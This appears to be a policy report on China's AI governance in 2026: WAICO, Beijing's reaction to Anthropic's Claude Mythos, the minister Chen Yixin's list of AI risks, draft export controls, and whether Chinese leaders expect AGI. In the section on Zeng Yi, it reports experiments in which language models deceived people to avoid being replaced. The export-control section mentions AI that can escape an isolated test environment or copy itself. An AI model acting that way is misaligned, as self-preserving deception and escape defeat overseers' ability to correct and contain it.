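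CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, expects WAICO to be more useful to China for widening its partnerships and gathering support for its positions at the UN than for writing principles. This fits the evidence better than the idea that WAICO will be a new global regulator, because officials have promised members training and technology and assured them that they will face few constraints.

China is seeking influence, but it is also offering governments what they say they want. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva ten days before the signing, governments put capacity building first in their submissions, while most non-governmental groups put safety first. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society accepts that China intends WAICO to compete with Western-led bodies, but notes that WAICO's programme closely matches a fund for AI skills, data and computing that Guterres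 has proposed. He recommends that Western countries take part as observers.

Xi's remarks on loss of control are also harder to dismiss as an attempt to win over the delegates in Shanghai because, given their priorities, he could have persuaded most of them with training places alone. Triolo calls his reference to safety groundbreaking and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that he could have written the passage himself. Xi later raised human control with Trump, and China's domestic safety documents had been moving toward the same concern for two years.

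The people who build and regulate the models show fewer signs of concern. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information, and he found loss of control largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities. He thinks China would be more receptive to joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

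Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group attributes the change to China's position in the AI race. While Chinese models lagged, officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and regulated applications instead. As the models approached the frontier, leaders had more reason to show foreign governments that they took the risks seriously. But the models were also becoming capable enough to cause serious harm, so genuine concern would have grown too. The timing of Xi's speech is consistent with both motives.

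China probably designed the proposals mainly to win influence, since its texts are mostly about access and development, as are all the specific pledges. The concern about risk seems real, but China has given up little for it so far, because none of these texts requires it to delay or restrict a model. The incident channel could test that concern more if Beijing had to tell its main rival when a Chinese model had escaped control.

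## Claude Mythos and the move to restrict exports of Chinese AI, 2026

ChatGPT had convinced Chinese officials that China was behind. Claude Mythos, which added to the tension before Xi's September talks with Trump, also made them fear that someone would use the model against Chinese computers.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find security flaws in software with little human help and write code that exploited some of them. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic said some of this skill came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. If so, other developers, including Chinese ones, could reach similar abilities just by improving their models.

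Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It shared a version with a group called Project Glasswing, which includes Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, so that members could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* puts the membership at dozens of organizations. None of the members Anthropic named at the launch was a Chinese company. Claude was already officially unavailable in China, and in 2025 Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services.

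Chinese users still benefit when Glasswing members repair programs used worldwide. But Chinese banks and power companies couldn't use Mythos to check their own systems. Chinese developers also couldn't use it for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

### Reactions from April to August

Few Chinese technology commentators openly doubted Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do. ChinaTalk describes their mood as "slightly-grudging esteem", although Claude is sometimes called "anti-China AI" in China because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports chip controls. The technology outlet GeekPark published a defence of the limited release. Its subsidiary Founder Park, which writes for entrepreneurs, was gloomier, arguing that leading companies might stop selling their best models to everyone, and that laboratories further behind would then be unable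 to distil them or even find out how they worked.

In June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China must develop an equivalent, according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. Zhou had a commercial reason to emphasize the danger, since 360 sells security products to the government and companies. But state media had voiced similar concerns, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

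Two people familiar with official discussions told Reuters in early July that the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times in August, described the same worry. Officials also questioned why Anthropic was denying China access to the model for normal purposes. They were not preparing immediate action against Anthropic, which doesn't operate in China and would probably lose little from Chinese sanctions at first.

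Both reports rely on anonymous sources, who may have wanted Washington to hear their complaints before the September summit. But in September a minister expressed the concern publicly.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article on 13 September in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's journal. Caixin gives its title as 全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展, which Cowhig (2026) translates as a call to build "a strong security barrier" for AI and promote its sound development. In the Chinese text, Chen lists six risks in this order:

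| Order | Risk | Chen's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | "Hostile forces" spreading political rumours with deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts |
| 2 | Cyberattack and defence | Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI finds flaws and builds malware more efficiently |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies gathering data with AI, and Chinese users putting sensitive information into foreign products |
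| 4 | Unequal technological development | Countries using blacklists, technology controls, standards and closed-source systems to hold others back |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability and outdated laws |
| 6 | Warfare | AI used for intelligence and target recognition in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

Chen wrote that cybersecurity was entering a stage in which attack and defence are fully automated and AI fights AI. He feared that attacks would become cheaper, require less skill and endanger China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, had given a similar warning in June. According to Martin,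 reports of software flaws had since reached record levels, but attacks had not risen in proportion.

Chen's main fear about political security was faked videos and mass-produced rumours, which people can make with much weaker systems than Mythos. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, Chen saw AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

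Chen's decision to list political security first is weaker evidence of his priorities than it seems, because the National Security Commission also put it first in its list of tasks in May 2023, and a security minister would be unlikely to put it anywhere else. It doesn't show that he would treat a wave of rumours as more urgent than an attack on the power grid.

Chen did not discuss Chinese hacking, although Anthropic had reported days earlier that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to search for unknown software flaws. The group had found several in a major security product. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Some people in China could evidently still use Claude despite Anthropic's restrictions, though this does not show that they had access to Mythos.

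Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thought Chen was drawing a red line before Chinese and American officials met to discuss AI risks, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. The article in the CAC's journal also appeared the day before the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, which alone may explain the timing. State media emphasized regulation in their coverage for foreign readers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) led with Chen's call for a system to prevent and control AI risks.

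### Manus and the closed-door meetings

Beijing was already trying to keep AI companies and technology in China when Chen wrote his article. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had Chinese founders and had moved from China to Singapore. The commerce ministry reviewed the deal, then the NDRC led a security review and in April 2026 ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase.

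The order came in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos, but two reviews of a deal signed in December had probably begun well before the announcement. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control law. In early June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security.

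Over the next month the commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. NDRC officials also attended. According to Reuters' sources, the talks covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. One source said officials also raised the ideas of making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Nothing had been settled, and the limits might apply only to future models.

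Legal experts had discussed a more detailed system at a roundtable in May, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. They proposed that developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, while more advanced technology would face a security review. The state would keep the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. That summer Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, also proposed that access to a model depend on its power and potential risks. Officials often use this account to signal their thinking, according to Bloomberg.

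### The draft controls of 16 October

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies cannot export at all or can export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table is based on *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Akin.

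| Proposed treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban | Models trained on China's most sensitive data ("core data"); AI that writes malicious code and evades detection, above set thresholds; high-performance agents used in defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure; some systems for detecting deepfakes in cross-border data |
| Licence | Core technology of the largest or leading models; models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category; AI that helps find software flaws; advanced agents; some chip designs; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips; some translation and voice recognition |
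| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; use of a model through an app or online service; lightweight versions on users' devices |

The licensing rule covers a large model's weights, source code, design and training methods if the model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

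No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). (MOFCOM is the commerce ministry.) The largest training runs used about a fifth of the threshold amount. Four models did exceed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranking test is the vaguest, because the ministries named no ranking body and a model could qualify by being popular.

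The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a model as covered if it was trained on important data and also has 2 trillion parameters. Both law firms list these as separate grounds for control, which makes the draft considerably broader.

Under the draft, a foreign company could pay to use a large Chinese model through an online service without a licence. Installing the model on the customer's own servers in Singapore would count as an export. Running it on the Chinese developer's servers there would also count as an export, but might qualify for an "automatic" licence.

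The public comment period closed on 15 November. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the measures as a draft whose final scope was undecided, so the new bans and licences had not taken effect.

A temporary registration requirement, however, has applied since 16 October. Companies must tell the commerce ministry before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. They must also register exports already under way on that date. Registration is separate from a licence, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn against treating the listed technologies as already restricted. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks officials want better information before they decide what to license.

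The clause on changes of control would also apply to a company like Manus. Under the final rules, Meta would need an export licence for a similar purchase, even if the start-up moved its headquarters to Singapore.

The government has gone further with robots. On 30 November the commerce ministry explained separate export controls, effective 29 December, on advanced robots and their components. The controls also cover software for walking robots, including systems for training AI models, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026).

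### How much was a response to Mythos

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official explanation that the October revision is routine and not aimed at any country. There is some truth in this, as China has been adding to the catalogue since 2001. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's American assets were sold, so Beijing was already using export controls to influence the sale of Chinese technology six years before Mythos.

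The entries on malicious code and software flaws fit Mythos best. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the proposed ban on powerful cyber tools also covers AI that can escape an isolated test environment or copy itself. The commerce ministry warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure. But limits on Chinese exports cannot protect a Chinese power company from an American model. At most, they could keep a Chinese equivalent away from people who might use it against China or anyone else.

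US restrictions gave Beijing a precedent. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both off worldwide. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in early July only some trusted American organizations could use Mythos. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, argues that the October draft gives Beijing matching powers over models, agents and chip designs.

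The dispute over distillation also worsened relations that summer. Anthropic accused Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team, of improperly training models on Claude's outputs. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies found to have stolen intellectual property. China's commerce ministry responded by threatening "all necessary measures", and officials began drawing up responses in case Washington acted, including sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to a restricted-entity list. The October controls differ from the retaliation officials were considering in August because they restrict Chinese exporters, though they may be useful in a later negotiation.

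China's own progress explains much of the rest. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic tasks for about half the running cost. That month, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). China now had models that foreign companies wanted to copy or buy, so its government had more reason to guard them than it would if they were far behind America's.

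The draft's tests reflect this commercial value because they select for size and rank as well as dangerous abilities. The Indian Express points out that several other entries carry no obvious risk of misuse. One covers software that lets different makes of chip work together, which Chinese developers use to get around shortages that American controls cause. The solar and biomedical entries have even less to do with Mythos.

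Mythos therefore probably explains some of the cyber entries and may have added urgency to the summer meetings. The effort to keep Chinese companies and technology in China began before Mythos, and the success of Chinese models gave officials a reason to extend it to model weights. Beijing might well have proposed many of the same controls without Mythos, though perhaps later and with less emphasis on hacking.

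### Open models and security

Chinese developers won users abroad largely by publishing their models' weights, and Xi praised open innovation in Shanghai in July. But if a Chinese laboratory published a model as good at hacking as Mythos, foreign governments and criminals could use it too, and the laboratory could not withdraw it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that the benefits of openness, such as prestige and weaker Western competitors, are spread widely, while the harm falls on a security establishment that doesn't want others to have these tools.

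Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had predicted in June that China would have a model that matched Mythos before the end of the year. Four ChinaTalk writers disagreed about what Beijing would do with such a model. Two thought officials would most likely give ministries and trusted companies access first. Another considered this as likely as an ordinary open release, and the fourth expected the state to keep the model secret. They had little recent evidence to go on, since Kimi K3 had just been released with open weights and no sign of close official scrutiny, less than two weeks after Reuters reported the talks on restricting access.

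In October the ministries tried to reconcile openness with control by offering automatic licences for open-source releases. A commerce ministry spokesperson suggested that companies could report a release and proceed immediately. Colville notes that no such procedure exists yet for technology, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects officials to monitor releases more than obstruct them, but they could later use the same system to delay or block one. Thorbecke similarly concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off open models, but is not doing so.

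The exemption for technology already public also gives companies a reason to publish quickly, before the final rules take effect. Four days after the draft came out, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, open-source software that makes models run more efficiently. Colville thinks such a release might need a licence under the new rules, because the software speeds up a DeepSeek model that ranked first in one popular ranking of model usage. He can't be sure, because the ministries did not specify which rankings count.

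A Chinese equivalent of Mythos would be harder to classify. The ministries offered automatic licences for restricted technologies, such as AI that finds software flaws, but not for banned ones, such as AI that writes sophisticated malware. A single general model may be able to do both. Officials would then have to decide whether its developer could publish it with minimal paperwork or could not export it at all.

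Leaving online services outside the controls is easier to defend because it can serve both commercial and security aims. The Indian Express describes it as a way to keep foreign users dependent on Chinese providers, and it would have that effect. But a provider can also cut off a customer who seems to be planning an attack, which it can't do once the customer has the model's weights.

Chen had complained a month earlier that other countries use national security as an excuse to control technology. The draft weakens that complaint, even though companies may still export most AI technology freely.

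The proposed controls also do little about hackers inside China, because they apply to transfers abroad and would not require developers to test a model's hacking capabilities before releasing it to Chinese users. The legal experts' May proposal would have gone further by keeping the most sensitive models from public release.

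## What Chinese leaders have been told about AI, and whether they expect AGI

In October 2026, Chinese officials proposed limits on exporting their best models. They could have done so without believing in AGI, because a model can be valuable, or dangerous in the wrong hands, long before it matches people at most intellectual work. Foreign analysts still disagree about whether China is racing towards AGI, and they often treat three separate claims as one: that Chinese leaders know AI is advancing fast, that they want AGI, and that they expect it soon. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

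The leaders' private briefings are secret, but outsiders can read the texts of two lectures to the legislature, some published views of the two scientists who lectured the Politburo on AI, and articles in the official press.

### Two lectures to the legislature

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, sometimes hears an expert lecture after it meets. Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave one of these lectures in the autumn of 2018. He said that AI had advanced greatly in single tasks, such as playing Go and recognizing faces, but that general AI was only in its starting phase (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*).

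Tan used "general AI" to mean something close to AGI, and he treated "strong AI" as another name for it. He compared it to the human brain, which can see, reason, plan and apply what it learns in one subject to another. He called all-round human-level intelligence in machines the field's "grand ultimate goal" and said the move from specialized to general AI was an inevitable trend. He told the committee that Google's DeepMind and Microsoft were already working on general AI.

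But Tan warned the committee not to expect general AI quickly. His list of public misconceptions included the ideas that AI was about to surpass people completely and that robots would rule the world within 30 years. He said AI systems were still very weak at abstraction and reasoning, and that the field had suffered several slumps after setting unrealistic goals. He thought general AI would take medium- and long-term work, and he wanted China to set goals in stages.

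Tan's lecture shows that by 2018 senior officials had heard a scientist the party trusted to address them describe human-level AI as a serious scientific aim. He spoke four years before ChatGPT, so his caution about timing is weak evidence of what lawmakers believed after its release.

Sun Ninghui, a specialist in computer architecture at the same academy, lectured the committee on 26 April 2024. Geopolitechs' *China's top lawmakers had a lecture* includes part of his text in English. Sun said the United States had long led in the core abilities of AI while China followed. He saw gaps in top talent, basic algorithms, large models, training data and computing power, and expected them to last a long time. He said Chinese AI chips were two to three generations behind, and adapting AI to industries outside the internet was still difficult and expensive.

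Sun's safety warnings were mostly about false or politically unwelcome content. He mentioned forged videos of leaders, fake news sites, a Hong Kong company that lost $35 million to a caller with a cloned voice, and models that favour Western values. He also worried that ChatGPT was collecting knowledge from its Chinese users that the United States could not get elsewhere.

He then set out three choices for China: closed or open technology, models or infrastructure, and the virtual or the real economy. The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024) interprets the lecture as presenting a strategy for strengthening the real economy and overcoming American restrictions. On this reading, Sun was advising lawmakers on how to live with a lasting American lead, and rushing to build AGI would have made little sense.

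Only the committee is certain to have heard both lectures, and Xi is not a member. The legislature posted the full text of Sun's lecture on its website four days later, but Chinese media gave it little coverage. Lawmakers also don't necessarily act on what they hear. Sun urged them to speed up work on a general AI law, and China still had none in 2026.

### Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning

Two scientists have lectured at Politburo study sessions on AI, Gao Wen in October 2018 and Zheng Nanning in April 2025. Xi chaired both sessions, so he heard both lectures. Xinhua's readouts leave out what they said.

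Gao published *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* on page 9 of the *People's Daily* on 24 February 2025, five weeks after DeepSeek released R1. In the article's opening, which is available in English, he called AI a strategic high ground in the competition between great powers. He wrote that whichever country took the lead would have a greater say in world affairs.

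Later in the full Chinese text, which the Chinese website Laoyaoba reprinted, Gao wrote that AI worldwide was in transition from "weak" to "strong" AI (由弱人工智能向强人工智能过渡). Weak AI usually means systems for particular tasks, and strong AI usually means AI at the human level. Two sentences later, he wrote that in "the more distant future" (更长远的未来) strong AI would have disruptive effects on everything, and that whoever broke through first would control what came next.

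The believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate quotes Gao's phrase about the transition as evidence that China is racing to AGI. Gao did describe a prize for the winner, but he gave no date, and the believer leaves out his words about the distant future. Gao seems to have thought that the transition had begun and that its largest effects were a long way off.

Gao's view of the technology also differed from Tan's earlier view. He wrote that large models were a prelude to general AI and would remain the main route to it for the foreseeable future. His advice was closer to existing policy. He recommended more Chinese chips, a national computing network, support for open-source models, and AI Plus. The risks he named were data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Gao directs Pengcheng Laboratory, which is a Huawei partner and is under American trade restrictions,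 so he also had an institutional interest in spending on domestic computing.

The article ran in a series on studying Xi's political thought, which suggests that the editors considered it compatible with the official line. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a political study guide for staff and students, lists Gao's article as optional reading and the readout of the April Politburo session as required reading. There is no public evidence that Xi or any other Politburo member read the article, although Gao may have made similar points to leaders in private.

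Even less is known about what Zheng told the Politburo. The readout, as translated by CSET (2025), records only that he explained the topic and made suggestions. Outsiders rely on a second-hand account for his own views. According to *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, Zheng thinks that processing data is not enough for AGI and that a machine must also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. At a major AI conference in July 2025, he described systems that would break a goal into tasks, carry them out and use the results to improve their own behaviour.

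Qian considers the Politburo lecture the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence with China's top leaders. The Politburo chose, or accepted, a lecturer who takes AGI seriously. But the lecturer made his July remarks three months after the session, and the party staff who helped prepare his lecture may have kept his theory of AGI out of it.

### AGI as a battle of narratives

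Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, takes AGI seriously but distrusts how Americans talk about it. In an interview that the financial news site Economic View published on 12 January 2025, eight days before DeepSeek released R1, he argued that the race to general AI is also a struggle over who controls the narrative (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*).

Part of Zhu's argument is that Americans have persuaded the world that general AI depends on enormous amounts of data, computing power and chips, which other countries can't match. As a result, he argues, companies elsewhere lose confidence and invest cautiously, while capital flows to the United States and funds more research there, making the belief partly self-fulfilling. Zhu wanted China to stop imitating the American approach and develop systems that learn from small amounts of data.

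He set a demanding standard for general AI but did not dismiss the idea. He required a system to handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions based on values. DeepSeek's R1 gave him some support soon afterwards, because the company had come close to the American frontier with fewer chips. But R1 is a large language model, the kind of system he thought China was relying on too heavily.

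Zhu also has a rival product to promote. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he says most company executives who talk about AGI use the word to raise funds and attract attention, and he presents Tong Tong, a simulated child his team created, as the first AGI agent.

The January interview appeared in Economic View, which belongs to China News Service. This state agency writes for Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan, the Chinese diaspora and foreigners with links to China, rather than for Chinese leaders. Zhu sits on the country's main political advisory body, which gives him a way to reach officials, but the interview is not evidence that he persuaded any of them.

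A later article on Huanqiu made a related point to readers in China, presenting practical use as China's own path for AI. It cited an appeal by Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, for Silicon Valley to be less obsessed with AGI and learn from how the Chinese put AI into daily life. Support from a famous American is especially useful to an editor who wants to defend AI Plus, so the article shows which view was welcome in print, but little about what leaders privately think of AGI.

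### Whether general AI means AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, and Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, argue that China has been pursuing AGI as state policy since 2017. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and ChinaTalk's sceptic hold that policy aims mainly at useful applications. The two sides disagree partly about what 通用人工智能, or general AI, means.

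Hannas and Chang told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They conclude that "both sides are talking the same endgame".

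CSET's own translators disagree. In a note to the Zhu interview, they explain that they chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system rather than one that resembles human cognition. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, by Hannas's team, also uses "General Purpose AI". The two positions are closer than they look, because a machine could match people at nearly every task without thinking like a person. Neither translation shows how capable a system officials have in mind, which is the important question for policy.

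Much of the argument about 2017 depends on one phrase in the State Council's AI plan of that year. The plan called for research on 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI". This is the last topic listed under big-data theory, one of eight fields in a box on basic research. The term "general AI" appears nowhere else in the plan, including its goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. For 2030, the council wanted major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence.

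Hannas's team is right that the plan names general AI, but listing it as a research topic is much less than making it a national goal. Johnson's account for the Jamestown Foundation is inconsistent on this point. Johnson first quotes the phrase as proof that the plan made general intelligence a core research target, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term.

Another sentence in the plan supports their case better. The State Council also wanted "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). This refers to people and machines working together, and it was one research aim among many, but it shows that the drafters were willing to put human-level performance in a state plan five years before ChatGPT.

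Official and semi-official writers have since explained general AI in different ways:

| Date | Text | Meaning given to general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | State Council's AI plan | None |
| 2018 | Tan's lecture to the legislature | Strong AI, with the human brain as the example |
| 2023 | *People's Daily* article on the Politburo's new phrase | AI that can do several kinds of task |
| January 2025 | Zhu's interview | AI that handles unlimited tasks, finds its own tasks and acts on values |
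| 2025 | Article on large models, on Huanqiu | Systems that learn efficiently, generalize, and set and complete their own tasks in changing surroundings |
| Around the end of 2025 | Interview with the scientist Zeng Yi, on Huanqiu | A widely useful tool close to or at the human level |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | None, but a separate item from large models |

Since 2023 the definitions have moved towards AGI, but the ambiguity remains. Zeng, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, distinguished general AI from superintelligence, which would exceed people in every respect. He described experiments in which today's language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and said that if general AI already behaves like this, superintelligence would be even more worrying. He was apparently counting existing chatbots, or something close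 to them, as general AI.

Qian argues from the wording of the Five-Year Plan that "general AI" means more than ChatGPT and its successors. The planners promised to explore pathways to general AI, and in the next sentence to develop general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries. They would hardly have needed both terms if the two meant the same thing. This is a good argument that the planners meant something beyond current models, but it doesn't show how far beyond.

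The two plans also differ in legal and political weight. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, an online discussion of the new wording, one comment objects that the phrase had been around since 2017, and a reply says that the earlier document was not a five-year plan. One participant notes that a five-year plan usually affects how officials earn promotion. Half a sentence in a five-year plan therefore matters more than a research topic in the 2017 document, though local officials can't easily demonstrate that they have "explored pathways".

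### Money and computing power

Spending is a better test of priorities than word choice. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that the "AI megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan cost only about $300 million and funded dozens of small research projects. Private spending was also far below American levels. In early 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. In 2024, Amazon spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion.

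The gap remained wide in 2026. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for the year. He accepts that Chinese companies are also rushing to build world-class models, but sees them competing mainly to make models efficient, get people to use them, and build them into phones, cars and robots. He attributes this to a shortage of chips and money, and to Beijing's policies.

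ChinaTalk's believer replies that spending is low because of American export controls, not low ambition, and that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they had them. The believer also cites the $47 billion third round of China's semiconductor fund. The sceptic answers that a government might want its own chips for ordinary economic or military reasons, so the fund doesn't show whether AGI is the aim.

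China's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip are clearer evidence of its leaders' views on AGI, because this time Beijing itself chose to restrict the supply. Chan reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its domestic chip industry. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate, would probably have bought as many of these chips as it could. Accepting slower progress now in return for a stronger chip industry later could make sense if leaders expected a contest lasting ten years or more. The import limits are therefore strong evidence that leaders don't expect AGI soon, but only weak evidence that they don't want it.

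Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) question whether data centres are the right thing to measure. Their paper, *Wuhan's AI Development*, finds that China's leading state-funded AI institutes are exploring routes to AGI other than large models, including ones that put AI into physical settings. If one of these routes worked, China might need fewer chips than its American rivals.

Their earlier study of peer-reviewed papers found Chinese scientists trying to reproduce reasoning, creativity, common sense, awareness and even motivation in machines. CSET's summary concludes that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". The papers are good evidence that the state funds this research and that serious scientists believe in it, but they don't show where it ranks among the government's other aims, because a large science budget supports many ideas that the leadership has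 never discussed.

### The missing central project

Neither side has identified a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project for AGI, in which the government gathers money, equipment and scientists to build one thing. China has run such a programme before, known as "two bombs, one satellite", which produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. Xi often praises it, but ChinaTalk finds that he has not used it as a model for a drive towards AGI. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads the party's commission on science and technology, said that China would not "blindly follow trends" or join unrestrained international competition. The believer dismisses Ding's statement as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans, which is possible.

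According to Jamestown, China doesn't need a single project. The state builds computing centres, sets standards and funds research and competitions, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to put breakthroughs to use on a large scale. Johnson lists the efforts that use the term "general AI". Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed Zhu's institute, founded in 2020. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition that drew more than 120 companies, and another in Anhui attracted more than 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai invited proposals in five subfields, including robots and brain-inspired AI.

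These examples show that it had become acceptable in several provinces to spend public money on projects labeled "general AI", but they are weaker evidence of a drive to reach AGI. Both competitions had "innovation application" in their names, and the Anhui organizers offered subsidies to teams that set up their projects in the province. Local governments compete for companies this way in many industries.

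Johnson also counts as AGI some things that officials called by other names. He writes that the industry ministry put AGI at the core of industrial strategy in June 2025, but the ministry's term was general large models (通用大模型), which officials wanted factories to use. He treats Xi's call at the April 2025 session to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI as a tacit endorsement of AGI, but Xi might have used the same words about another technology, such as electric cars.

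A secret project is harder to rule out. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese officials say little about AGI in public, so foreigners speculate, sometimes about a hidden Manhattan Project. A project on the American scale would need many advanced chips, and China's largest AI companies were complaining in 2026 that they couldn't get enough. The state could be running a smaller secret programme, but none of these analysts offers evidence of one.

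### What the laboratories believe

The clearest Chinese statements about AGI come from company founders. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek says "our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

Jamestown overstates the significance of Wu's remark when it presents it as a sign that the party and state consider AGI attainable and necessary. Wu runs a listed company that sells computing power, so he has a strong commercial reason to predict huge demand for it. Other executives disagree with him. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to reach it. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems of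 development.

Officials who met these founders did not adopt their goal of building AGI. ChinaTalk's sceptic concludes from the 2025 government work report that if Liang went to the premier to argue for AGI, he "came out empty-handed".

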